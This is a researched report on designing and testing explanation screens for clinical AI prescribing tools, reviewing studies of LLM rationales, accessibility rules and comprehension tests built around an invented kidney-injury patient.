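The three medical studies used multiple-choice questions, and many of the models were small or are now out of date, so a prescribing team should test the model it plans to use. The team could change the patient's creatinine, weight or allergies in a test case and check that both the recommendation and the rationale change as a pharmacist would expect.

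### Radiologists with step-by-step rationales

Two experiments published in 2026 tested how written rationales affect doctors' decisions, and their results differed. Both were about diagnosis from images, not prescribing.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format: a plain answer (63 words on average), a ranked list of five diagnoses (209 words) or a step-by-step rationale (189 words).

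Radiologists shown step-by-step rationales were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the plain answer (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the ranked list nor the plain answer significantly improved accuracy over working without AI.

However, asking GPT-4 for steps also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of 20 cases (80%) with step-by-step prompting and 15 (75%) with the plain prompt. That extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, if every radiologist got it right with correct advice and none did without it.

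When the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis as the plain-answer group. When they kept only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with steps and 89.6% with the plain answer, but the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. The second analysis compares the formats more fairly, but it uses fewer cases and excludes those where the advice differed most.

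Spitzer and colleagues' results don't show that the steps helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors more than the plain answer did, although the researchers think the steps helped. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with the steps. With the plain answer, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The steps seem to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses most often with the ranked list, adopting its first diagnosis in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong.

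### Primary care physicians and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an image classifier to predict the skin condition and GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to write reasons for the prediction. Other participants saw the prediction with a confidence level alone, a heat map, or similar images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI.

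The 623 lay participants each judged whether moles were melanoma in 12 images, ten with a correct prediction and two with a wrong one. When the prediction was right, written reasons raised accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the prediction was wrong, written reasons lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the prediction alone. For one benign but irregular mole that the classifier had labelled melanoma, GPT-4V matched the irregularities to the textbook signs of melanoma. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

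The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible conditions from a photograph, without a history or an examination. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written rationale raised it by 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points was not significant, and the confidence interval ranged from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better. The rationale did make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, raising the correlation between the two from 0.08 without AI to 0.49.

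Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, but that accuracy was already low, and a doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway scores no worse by adopting the AI's mistake. The result is therefore weaker evidence of resilience than Xu and colleagues suggest. The results of 320 medical students who did the same task are better evidence for the role of expertise, because a larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right.

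The researchers also randomised whether participants saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own first answer. Among physicians shown written rationales, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. This was the largest increase for any display. Average final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

### Why the two experiments differ

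The most important difference is that Spitzer and colleagues changed the prompt, which changed the diagnoses as well as the text, while Xu and colleagues added text to predictions from a separate classifier. Writing reasons could not improve those predictions, so the study by Xu and colleagues is a more direct test of whether the text itself helps.

The radiologists were also better able to check what they read, because they were working in their own specialty and had a case description. They could compare a step about liver masses with the written findings, whereas the primary care physicians had one photograph from another specialty. The timing of the advice may also have contributed. All the radiologists with AI had its advice before giving their only answer, while some of the primary care physicians committed to a diagnosis first.

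The results may also conflict less than they appear to. The estimated gain from adding reasons was 7.2 points in one experiment (0.3 to 14.2) and −8.1 points in the other (−20.7 to 4.4). A true benefit of two or three points would fit both results.

### When a rationale cites its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that links its answers to guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, many of them about diagnosis or treatment. After seeing the system's answer and judging whether each passage it cited supported that answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

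Their response depended strongly on whether at least one citation looked supportive:

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician adopted the right answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing the answer, so some may have accepted the answer first and then read the passage generously. Every participant saw citations, so the study can't show how they would have responded to the same answers without them. These physicians had to examine every passage before moving on, whereas a busy prescriber may only notice that there is a link.

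Chanda and colleagues suspect that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the evidence that makes the answer correct. A rationale for the invented patient might recommend 750 mg of vancomycin every 12 hours and link to a real guideline on vancomycin monitoring. If the linked passage gives only the target exposure, it supports that target but doesn't show that the recommended dose would reach it.

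### Language-model advice on medication

The studies in this section show only how whole systems perform, because none compared the same medication advice with and without its rationale. In the most controlled study, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, two junior pharmacists checked 213 prescriptions, of which 62 were inappropriate. They caught 55% of the inappropriate ones unaided and 98% with alerts from the language model. Each alert described the problem, gave supporting evidence from the drug's package insert and recommended an action.

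The system looked up each drug by its code and put the relevant parts of the insert into the prompt. Without this step, the model made false statements, including wrong dosing advice and invented interactions, about 19.7% of prescriptions. With it, the figure was 4.7%, and eight of the ten remaining errors concerned interactions.

Even with the evidence shown in the alerts, the pharmacists accepted five of the model's 15 false alarms and dismissed the other ten. False alarms would make up a larger share of alerts in a hospital with fewer prescribing errors. About 80% of the model's alerts were right in this sample, where 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate. The researchers estimate that only 35% would be right if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate.

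The test also left out much of what makes prescribing difficult. The sample contained no clinically significant drug interactions, and the model had no data on allergies, earlier medicines or kidney function. It could have compared the invented patient's vancomycin order with the package insert, but it would not have had the raised creatinine result.

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists in Singapore 40 invented patient cases, with a median of 13 medication orders each and 91 prescribing errors in total. The pharmacists identified 46% of the errors alone and 61% with advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together.

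The pharmacists' accuracy on dosing errors fell from 52% to 43% when they had the model's help. Ong and colleagues point to differences in dosing practice between regions and institutions, and to the model's general training data, which may not match current local guidance. Searching reference texts did not improve this model's accuracy (49%, compared with 51% without the search), so the pharmacists used the model without the search. A display that gives dosing advice should therefore calculate the dose with a tested formula or dosing program and use the language model only to describe the result.

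For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records of real patient encounters at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics and found false statements in 3.4% of encounters, most often a misread abbreviation or drug name. They judged that the system had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, however, clinicians removed a risk present in their first notes when they revised them.

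*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomised trial, found no clear effect on prescribing. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), so a substantial benefit or harm remains possible. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the corresponding encounters and partly in 57.3%.

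### Designing the rationale

A rationale has to be short enough to read in the time available. At a typical adult reading speed of 240 words a minute, one of GPT-4's step-by-step rationales for the radiologists would take about 47 seconds to read, more than twice the 20 seconds assumed for the prescribing doctor. If tests show that reasoning in steps improves a language model's advice, a designer can still prompt the model to do so and then display a shorter explanation.

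For the invented patient, the rationale could be about 65 words long (the creatinine values are invented too):

| Text on the screen | Origin |
|---|---|
| Estimated risk of kidney injury: 35%, compared with 10% for the reference patient. | Prediction model |
| The estimate is higher partly because creatinine is raised (15 points) and the patient is receiving piperacillin-tazobactam (10 points). | SHAP values |
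| Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL today at 06:10, 1.2 yesterday. | Patient's record |
| In a randomised trial of short courses, kidney injury was similar with cefepime. | ACORN trial |
| Not considered: urine output, or contrast dye used in scans this week. | List of the model's inputs |

The screen should show the source of each line in the rationale, because different sources need different checks. A pharmacist can check a doubtful creatinine value by opening the laboratory result, but needs the publication to check a claim about a trial. The software should copy values and drug names directly from the record so that the language model cannot alter them. Where the model has interpreted a doctor's note, the display should include the original words, because abbreviations were misread in Kenya.

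Links should open the exact passage and show the document's date. A pharmacist can decide in advance which passages support which standard statements. For other statements, the display could indicate whether the source establishes the advice or only concerns the same subject, as Chanda and colleagues suggest. If the search finds nothing suitable, the display should indicate this. For example, when a drug was missing from its database, the prescription checker with package inserts flagged it for manual review.

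The rationale should be worded neutrally, because a confident tone is no indication of how likely the advice is to be right. Xu and colleagues note that their prompt may have encouraged such a tone.

The line about what was not considered should come from the system's list of inputs. A language model's own list of omissions may be incomplete, just as the explanations in the hint test often left out what had influenced the answer. The display should also separate information the system never uses from information missing for this patient. If the system never uses urine output, the doctor has to account for it separately every time, but if today's creatinine is missing, the pharmacist can order the test and run the model again.

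## Laying out a screen that every clinician can read

A doctor with 20 seconds on a ward round may read only the first two lines of the AI's rationale for the invented patient. The designer must choose what those lines contain, what appears beside them, and what stays hidden until someone asks for it.

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews layouts that designers have tried, drawing on 43 papers from 2015 to 2024. It lists 15 types of information that a screen can show, in five groups: the model's inputs, its outputs, explanations, outside knowledge such as normal ranges, and background on the model and its data. It also describes 12 design patterns, or reusable solutions to common layout problems. Twelve health professionals commented on the patterns in interviews, and 14 interface designers used them to sketch screens, but no clinician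 then worked with those sketches. Only eight of the 43 papers concerned treatment planning. The patterns are therefore a useful list of options, but a pattern's inclusion doesn't show that it works.

Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, reviewed 42 interfaces, 17 of them general-purpose tools. Most relied on charts, usually bar charts of feature attributions, and only one relied mainly on text. In the user studies covered by the review, people unfamiliar with machine learning often misunderstood attribution charts. Interfaces that offered more ways to explore the data also tended to be more crowded. Cálem and colleagues found no standard method for evaluating the interfaces, so their review can't rank the layouts.

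### The advice

The screen could open with the estimated risk or with a suggested action. An estimate leaves the decision to the doctor but takes longer to act on, while an action on its own gives no sense of how serious the problem is. Both fit in two lines (assuming that the model predicts kidney injury over seven days):

> Risk of kidney injury in the next 7 days: 35% (10% for the reference patient)
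>
> Suggested: repeat creatinine tomorrow morning. Alternative: replace piperacillin-tazobactam if another antibiotic can treat the infection.

The blood test comes first because, with the thresholds worked out earlier, a 35% risk justifies a test but not a new antibiotic.

A coloured "high risk" label would be faster to read, but it would hide the number that the doctor and pharmacist need when they talk. A chart could instead mark this patient's estimate among those of other patients. Five of the 12 professionals whom Sheng and colleagues interviewed liked this kind of comparison, and four warned that a poor choice of comparison patients could mislead. The chart takes up more room than "10% for the reference patient", so it belongs behind a link.

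### The main reasons

The recommendation for the invented patient has only two reasons, but one from a real model may have dozens. One doctor in the design sessions run by Naiseh and colleagues thought five or six would be enough. Nobody in those sessions tested that number, and a doctor could read only two or three in the time available.

Grouping related inputs makes a short list more informative. Six of the eight doctors in the design sessions grouped inputs in their sketches, for example by combining everything about a patient's smoking into one value. They proposed both ready-made groups and groups that each user could create. Ready-made groups are safer on a ward, because a doctor and a pharmacist who used different groups would see different main reasons for the same patient.

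Each reason should appear beside the value behind it, as in "Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL, up from 1.2 yesterday: adds 15 points", so that the doctor doesn't have to find the value elsewhere on the screen. Naiseh and colleagues point to research showing that people can give extra weight to whatever comes first or last in a sequence. Some doctors wanted to choose the order of the reasons themselves, but a fixed order, with the largest contribution first, makes it harder to put a favourite explanation at the top.

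Clinicians who ask for reasons may also mean something different from what designers expect. One designer in the workshop held by Sheng and colleagues had shown feature attributions to clinicians who wanted evidence for and against the AI's decisions, but they told him they preferred published research. The display for the invented patient should therefore put the sentence about the cefepime trial next to the option of replacing the drug.

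### Bars or sentences

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of what an explanation contains from the effect of how it looks. They used QCancer, which estimates cancer risk, rather than a prescribing tool. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, read about fictional patients and rated how well they understood the explanations.

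The experiment compared two attribution methods. One was SHAP. The other, Occlusion-1, resets one input at a time to a baseline value, like the "removing one factor at a time" calculation for the invented patient. Everyone saw SHAP as a bar chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a bar chart, and the other half saw it as a list of sentences. These were the average ratings of understanding, out of 10:

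| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1, chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1, sentences | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Format mattered more than method to the public. Members of the public rated the two charts about the same, and rated sentences about one point higher than a chart of the same numbers. The medical students rated the chart and the sentences similarly. Their preference for Occlusion-1 over SHAP was statistically significant only with sentences, but the estimated advantage was similar with the chart (0.67 and 0.51 points). They also trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart, but sentences did not significantly increase their trust. The case for text is therefore weaker for clinicians than for patients.

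The comparison of methods is also confounded, because the captions and colours differed too. The ratings measured only how well people thought they understood. When participants had to pick the correct definition of SHAP's percentages from four choices, neither group reliably beat chance.

Sentences suit the invented patient because there are only two reasons, and both point the same way. They can also be read aloud over the phone. Bars are more useful when a display compares many reasons, some raising the risk and others lowering it.

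The sentences need careful wording. One in the experiment stated that difficulty swallowing increased a patient's risk "by 30.793%". The decimals suggest far more precision than a risk model has, and the percentage could mean either percentage points or a relative increase. The six contributions for this patient also add up to 108 points, far above the estimated risk of 31.9%, because removing any one factor also removes its interactions with the others. A clearer sentence would be "Without difficulty swallowing, the estimate would be about 1%."

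### Normal ranges and trends

Clinicians can't remember the normal range of every test, so Sheng and colleagues recommend putting the range beside the patient's value or marking abnormal values on a chart. But a value can stay within the normal range despite a clinically important change. If the laboratory's range for creatinine is 0.7 to 1.3 mg/dL, a patient whose level rises from 0.8 to 1.2 within a week is still within the range but meets the definition of acute kidney injury, because the level has reached 1.5 times the baseline.

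The invented patient's 1.4 is just above that range, which looks minor. The trend is more worrying. Creatinine has risen by 0.2 since yesterday, and a rise of 0.3 within 48 hours would count as acute kidney injury. A result of 1.5 tomorrow morning could therefore be enough. The screen can show this in one row:

| Test | Yesterday | Today, 06:10 | Normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.2 | **1.4, above range** | 0.7–1.3 |

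A small line chart is better once there are more than a few results. For vancomycin, it could show measured blood levels as dots and predicted levels as a dashed line, to help clinicians tell them apart. The time axis should also mark each dose, because a blood level is hard to interpret unless the clinician knows when the patient last received the drug.

The screen has to mark any values the software fills in for missing results. Some systems carry the last measurement forward, which could make a two-day-old creatinine look like today's.

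### AICare

AICare is an interactive display built largely around trends. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested it in nephrology and obstetrics. It estimates dialysis patients' risk of death within a year and the risk of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies, but it doesn't recommend prescriptions.

The main chart shows how a patient's risk has changed from visit to visit. A searchable list beside it shows test results and other inputs, each with an importance score. Clicking an input adds its history to the chart. A language model writes a summary, and a separate view compares the patient with others.

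Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, each judged ten past cases, five with AICare and five with a static table of the same patient data:

| Measure | Clinicians measured | With AICare | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 16 | 41.6 | 47.5 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 16 | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 118 | 113 |
| Correct judgements | 8 | 72.5% | 62.5% |

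The differences in workload and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was only four correct judgements out of 40 and was not significant. AICare therefore made clinicians more confident without clear evidence that it made them more accurate. The experiment compared having both predictions and charts with having neither, so it can't show the effect of the layout alone.

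Clinicians rated the risk trend as the most useful feature, but several called the chart "messy" or "too narrow" when it showed multiple test results at once. Separate small charts that share a time axis would avoid the clutter.

Screen recordings showed that the nine senior clinicians inspected points on the curve much more often than the three junior ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the experts were testing the AI's reasoning, while the novices were using it to organise their own. This is plausible, but three junior clinicians are too few to support a separate design for junior staff.

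A tidier layout would not fix two of AICare's problems. Its importance scores come from attention weights, which can't show whether a result raised or lowered the risk. Its language model also made mistakes. One doctor reported that it had flagged digestive disease for a patient whose record showed none.

### Uncertainty

The screen can show a range beside a single estimate, or a shaded band around the line for a prediction over time. For the invented patient, it could read "35% (likely range 28% to 38%)". Every value in that range supports the same action, so a short note could add that the uncertainty doesn't change the suggestion. With the wider range of 15% to 60% considered earlier, the note should instead state that the choice of antibiotic is unclear.

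A "confidence" score is shorter but easy to misread. In materials for their design sessions, Naiseh and colleagues used a model that predicted with about 72% confidence that a patient did not have cancer. In the same format, the invented patient's result would be "no kidney injury, 65% confidence". That sounds reassuring, even though the patient's risk is more than three times the reference patient's.

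### Detail on request

Sheng and colleagues describe a pattern in which explanations stay hidden until the clinician asks for them. The idea is that clinicians usually need an explanation only when they disagree with the AI. One doctor in the prescription-screening sessions sketched a similar design, with a short summary on top and the full attributions and counterfactuals underneath. Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with the risk trend and the three main factors, although they didn't test that version of AICare.

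The weakness of this approach is that clinicians can agree with wrong advice. *Why we believe chatbots* proposes that optional explanations help mainly people already motivated to check, and that others need steps built into the task. The proposal is untested and concerns chatbots in general, but it is a good reason not to put an essential warning behind a link.

The invented patient's screen could have these layers:

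| First view | One click away | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name and time of the estimate | All contributions, as bars | How well the model performed in tests |
| 35%, its range and the 10% comparison | Charts of creatinine, vancomycin levels and doses | How the team chose the reference patient |
| Suggested test and the alternative, with the trial result | Estimate without piperacillin-tazobactam | Full list of inputs |
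| Two reasons, with values and dates | Comparison with other patients | Details of the training data |
| Missing or outdated inputs | Source passages | |
| Where the model's data came from | | |

The last item in the first view is there because three of the professionals Sheng and colleagues interviewed wanted to know straight away whether the training data came from their own hospital or another one. Technical details of the model can be shown later.

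Some clinicians will want to change an input and see how the estimate changes. This is useful when a pharmacist suspects that a laboratory result is wrong. However, Sheng and colleagues warn that changing one input without changing others that normally move with it may give inaccurate results. Changing treatment inputs is riskier still. One kidney specialist hoped to adjust drugs and doses to see how a patient's blood pressure would respond, but a model trained only to predict outcomes can't reliably show this.

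### Colour, contrast and text size

About one man in 12 and one woman in 200 of northern European descent have a red-green colour deficiency. SHAP charts usually show factors that raise the risk in red and those that lower it in blue, colours that most of these people can tell apart. Red and green bars are a much worse choice, but the Occlusion-1 charts in the experiment by Rago and colleagues used them. Three of the 69 medical students reported colour blindness, but the paper doesn't give their results separately.

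The main international standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) from the World Wide Web Consortium. It measures contrast with this formula:

contrast = (luminance of the lighter colour + 0.05) ÷ (luminance of the darker colour + 0.05)

Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, so black text on white has a contrast of 1.05 ÷ 0.05, or 21:1. Pure red has a luminance of about 0.21, which gives 4:1 on white, enough for a bar but not for ordinary text. Red beside a standard dark green gives only 1.3:1, so the two would look almost the same on a black-and-white printout.

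The current version is WCAG 2.2. These are its most relevant requirements at Level AA, the level that regulators usually adopt:

| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Contrast of at least 4.5:1 |
| Large text (18 point, or 14 point bold) | Contrast of at least 3:1 |
| Bars, lines, icons and controls | Contrast of at least 3:1 with neighbouring colours |
| Colour | Never the only way of conveying information |
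| Enlargement | Text still works at 200% of its normal size |
| Narrow screens | No sideways scrolling at a width of 320 pixels, except for content such as large tables |
| Keyboard | Every function works without a mouse, and the selected item is visible |
| Charts and images | A text equivalent |
| Buttons and links | At least 24 by 24 pixels, or enough space around them |

WCAG sets no minimum font size, so a designer has to check that the screen is readable from where people stand, which may be a metre or more from a ward computer. Adding a plus or minus sign and the word "raises" or "lowers" to each bar would let clinicians read it without relying on colour.

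### Keyboards, screen readers and shared computers

A screen reader speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display. It can't interpret a waterfall chart from the image, so the chart needs a text equivalent, such as "The estimate starts at 10%. Creatinine adds 15 points and piperacillin-tazobactam adds 10, giving 35%." If the first view already uses sentences, most of this text is already written. Tables need proper column headings in the code so that the user hears "creatinine, today, 1.4" instead of only numbers. When a new result changes the estimate, the software should announce the change without moving the user to another part of the page.

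AICare shows exact values when the user hovers over a point on the chart. Hovering is impossible on most touchscreens and with a keyboard alone, so a display like this should also list the values in a table.

On a phone or tablet, the same content can run in one column, with the advice first, then the reasons and the values. On a shared computer, a doctor may sit down in front of the previous patient's estimate, so the patient's name and the time of the estimate should stay visible while the user scrolls. If clinicians can enlarge the text, the setting should apply on every computer they log in to.

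Plain wording helps everyone, including people who are tired or working in a second language. "Adds 15 points to the estimate" is better than "SHAP value: +0.15". Drug names are safer written out than abbreviated.

None of the layout studies in this section reports how clinicians with disabilities used a display. Cálem and colleagues discuss accessibility but measure it by counting charts and controls. They rate an interface as having low visual complexity if it offers fewer than six kinds of visual output and shows fewer than four at once. A screen could easily meet that test and still be unusable without a mouse. Design teams should recruit clinicians who use screen readers, magnification or only a keyboard, and some with colour vision deficiencies.

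### Accessibility rules for US health providers

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required organisations that receive its funding, including hospitals and small clinics, to make their web content and mobile apps meet WCAG 2.1 Level AA. The rule also covers content they provide through contractors or under licence. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) delayed the deadlines by a year, to May 11, 2027 for organisations with 15 or more employees and May 10, 2028 for smaller ones. The Department of Justice also delayed its similar rule for state and local governments by a year.

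As of December 2026, the HHS deadlines have not arrived, but the general ban on disability discrimination in federally funded programmes already applies. Reed Smith's *OCR extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Section 504*, a law firm's summary, reports that HHS intends to review the digital requirements further, so they could still change. HHS's example is a page where patients book vaccinations, and a hospital should take legal advice on whether the rule also covers a prescribing display that only staff use. Designing to WCAG 2.2 is sensible either way, because it keeps the contrast, keyboard and text requirements of 2.1 and adds others, such as a minimum button size.

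### Before or after the clinician's own judgement

Advice that appears first can influence what a clinician notices. Some systems therefore hide it until the clinician has entered a decision, including a tool for eye doctors that Sheng and colleagues describe. Nine of their 12 interviewees thought this might help novices most. Three said that urgent predictions, such as a high risk of sepsis, should appear immediately.

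Some evidence on when to show the AI's advice comes from the dermatology diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues. When the advice came first, the accuracy of primary care physicians shown written reasons depended more on whether the AI was right, although their average accuracy hardly changed.

A doctor who drafts an order has already made a judgement, so a checker that runs at signing can give its advice afterwards without requiring an extra step. The disadvantage is that the doctor then has to reopen a finished task. With dosing software, the pharmacist could enter a dose before seeing the recommendation. This takes more time, but it lets the team measure how much the advice changes the doses pharmacists choose.

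The doctor treating the invented patient should see the warning immediately, because treatment is already under way and the doctor has only 20 seconds to consider the warning. The pharmacist has about two minutes, and could review the order and the laboratory results before opening the estimate.

### Making clinicians think before accepting

Deliberate friction, the use of small obstacles to slow approval, is one of five principles that Naiseh and colleagues propose, along with engaging the user, challenging habits, guiding attention, and supporting training and learning. Their prescription-screening study found ten ways in which explanations failed, five involving clinicians who skipped them and five involving clinicians who misapplied them. Different failures need different changes to the screen. The responses below are suggestions that their study did not test:

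| What went wrong | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The explanation looked too long | Show two reasons first |
| It repeated familiar facts | Show what has changed since the last check |
| The clinician looked only for agreement | Put the strongest reason against the advice beside it |
| The clinician doubted where it came from | Name the pharmacist who reviewed the rule or model, and the date |
| It looked like previous explanations | Highlight what is unusual about this patient |

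An "Are you sure?" box is a poor way to make clinicians pause, because they can dismiss it without reading anything. A better prompt is specific to the patient, such as "The latest creatinine is two days old. Order a new test, or continue with the old result?" It appears only when there is something to check, and answering it requires a decision. Designers should also avoid requiring a written reason only from clinicians who reject the advice, since this makes accepting it easier.

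A stronger kind of friction is to show clinicians two opposing cases. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a study in which doctors and students see arguments for two competing diagnoses instead of one recommendation. The study was still collecting data and had no results. Every participant also gets the single recommendations first, so practice could affect the comparison. In a prescribing version, the case for replacing piperacillin-tazobactam would be that the model's estimate falls to 20% without it. The case against would be that kidney injury was similar with cefepime in the trial. This could help an undecided doctor, but it would take too long for routine orders.

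### Alert fatigue and time

Clinicians who see many unnecessary alerts may start dismissing them unread, a problem known as alert fatigue. The Korean anticoagulant checker flagged 88 prescriptions in two days, of which 12 needed an intervention. If a pharmacist spent 30 seconds on each alert, the other 76 would take 38 minutes. A compulsory ten-second question on every alert would add about 15 minutes, mostly on prescriptions that needed no intervention.

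Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts but misses more patients who need help. Interrupting people less often does less harm. A kidney-injury display could combine the approaches of the two opioid overdose alerts, a flag in the record and an interruption at signing. If the predicted risk is between 12.5%, the threshold for a blood test, and 40%, a line in the record could suggest the test, as it would for the invented patient. Above 40%, where a new antibiotic becomes worthwhile, a box could appear before the doctor signs.

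The software shouldn't repeat a warning that the doctor has already considered unless the estimate or the data have changed meaningfully. After launch, the team can record how many alerts lead to an action and how many doctors dismiss within a second or two. A high rate of instant dismissals suggests that doctors have stopped reading the alerts.

Time measurements from experiments may not apply on a ward. AICare made no significant difference to the time per case, but its users worked in a quiet office with a researcher present. An extra five seconds would matter little there, but on a ward it would use up a quarter of the 20 seconds the prescribing doctor has.

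## Testing whether clinicians understand the display

A doctor may see on the invented patient's screen that creatinine adds 15 points to the risk estimate and call the explanation clear, but still wrongly expect the patient's risk to fall by 10 points without piperacillin-tazobactam. To find such misunderstandings before launch, a team has to measure separately whether clinicians read the chart correctly, can predict what the model would do for another patient, notice a faulty explanation, and feel that they understand.

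### Questions about the invented patient

Suppose the screen shows the 35% estimate, the 10% for the reference patient, and the two contributions (15 points for raised creatinine and 10 for piperacillin-tazobactam). A team could ask:

| What it measures | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chart | What does "+15" beside creatinine mean? | Creatinine accounts for 15 of the 25 points between this estimate and the reference patient's |
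| Reading the chart | The doctor stops piperacillin-tazobactam today. What will the patient's risk be? (a) 25% (b) 20% (c) Still 35% (d) The chart can't show this | (d) |
| Predicting the model | Another patient has the same creatinine but takes vancomycin alone. The software warns at 25% or above. Will it warn? | No, the estimate is 20% |
| Spotting a fault | Compare this explanation with the patient's record. Is anything wrong? | Yes, the explanation lists piperacillin-tazobactam, but this version of the record shows cefepime |
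| Feeling of understanding | "I understand why the model gave this estimate." Do you agree, from 1 to 5? | None |

The question about stopping the drug reveals two mistakes. Participants who answer 25% have subtracted the attribution, while those who answer 20% have the model's new estimate right but have mistaken it for the effect on the patient. Anyone who answers "still 35%" needs a follow-up question, because a pharmacist who remembers the ACORN trial could choose it for a good reason that isn't on the chart. Some participants will guess that "the chart can't show this" is the safe choice, so the team should also offer that option in a question the chart does answer.

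In the prediction question, a careful reader might subtract the drug's 10 points, get 25% and expect a warning. That guess is sensible because the chart doesn't show how the two factors interact. If most participants get this wrong, more training wouldn't help, so the team should change the screen to include the estimate without the drug.

Clinicians can also correctly predict what a model will do from medical knowledge alone. In the sepsis diagnosis study with LIME that Gambetti and colleagues describe, before physicians saw any explanation, they ranked the three features they thought the model had used. Gambetti and colleagues report 69% agreement between the physicians' choices and LIME's features. This is close to a prediction test, but it measures how well LIME's reasons matched the physicians' expectations. To measure what the explanations taught them, a team would have to compare predictions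 made with and without the explanation.

Clinicians can spot a fault only if it conflicts with something they can see or already know. If the software swapped the two contributions, giving creatinine 10 points and the drug 15, the total would still be right and both reasons would sound plausible. Only the team's own tests of the model would find that error.

A wrong prediction is different from a faulty explanation. Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero compared two interfaces for predicting sepsis risk, a diagnostic task, and deliberately included incorrect predictions. A clinician might reject an incorrect prediction because the patient looks well, without understanding the explanation.

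### The sepsis tool with 98% correct readings

The highest score for reading SHAP values comes from a study of a diagnostic tool rather than a prescribing one. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the tool's screen for real, anonymised patients, with and without SHAP values. Each clinician completed eight assessments. The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 (98%) and reported in all 240 that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result. All 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values.

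The meaning of the 98% depends on the questions clinicians were asked, and the study's abstract doesn't define a correct interpretation. The tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, estimates the risk of sepsis within 24 hours from up to 22 inputs. Its authorised screen lists these inputs under headings for parameters that increase or decrease the risk, as shown in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024), a copy of the regulator's summary. If the study used a similar screen and asked only whether an input raised or lowered the score, clinicians could have answered by reading the headings.

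The same screen suggests some harder questions. Its example patient has a white blood cell count of 11.5, slightly above many laboratories' normal range, but the screen lists it among the inputs that decrease the risk. This is probably because the reference value is the average score of the patients used to train the model. All of those patients had suspected infections, so a count of 11.5 may have been unremarkable among them. A clinician who assumes the comparison is with a healthy person could conclude that the software is broken.

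The example patient's score is 92 out of 100, but according to the summary, users should not interpret it as a probability. In the validation study, about 70% of patients in the "very high" category, which starts at 87.2, had sepsis (23 of 33). A clinician could therefore interpret every SHAP value correctly and still overestimate the patient's risk by reading 92 as 92%. The mistake is easy to make, since even *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, a research paper about the tool, describes its output as a probability.

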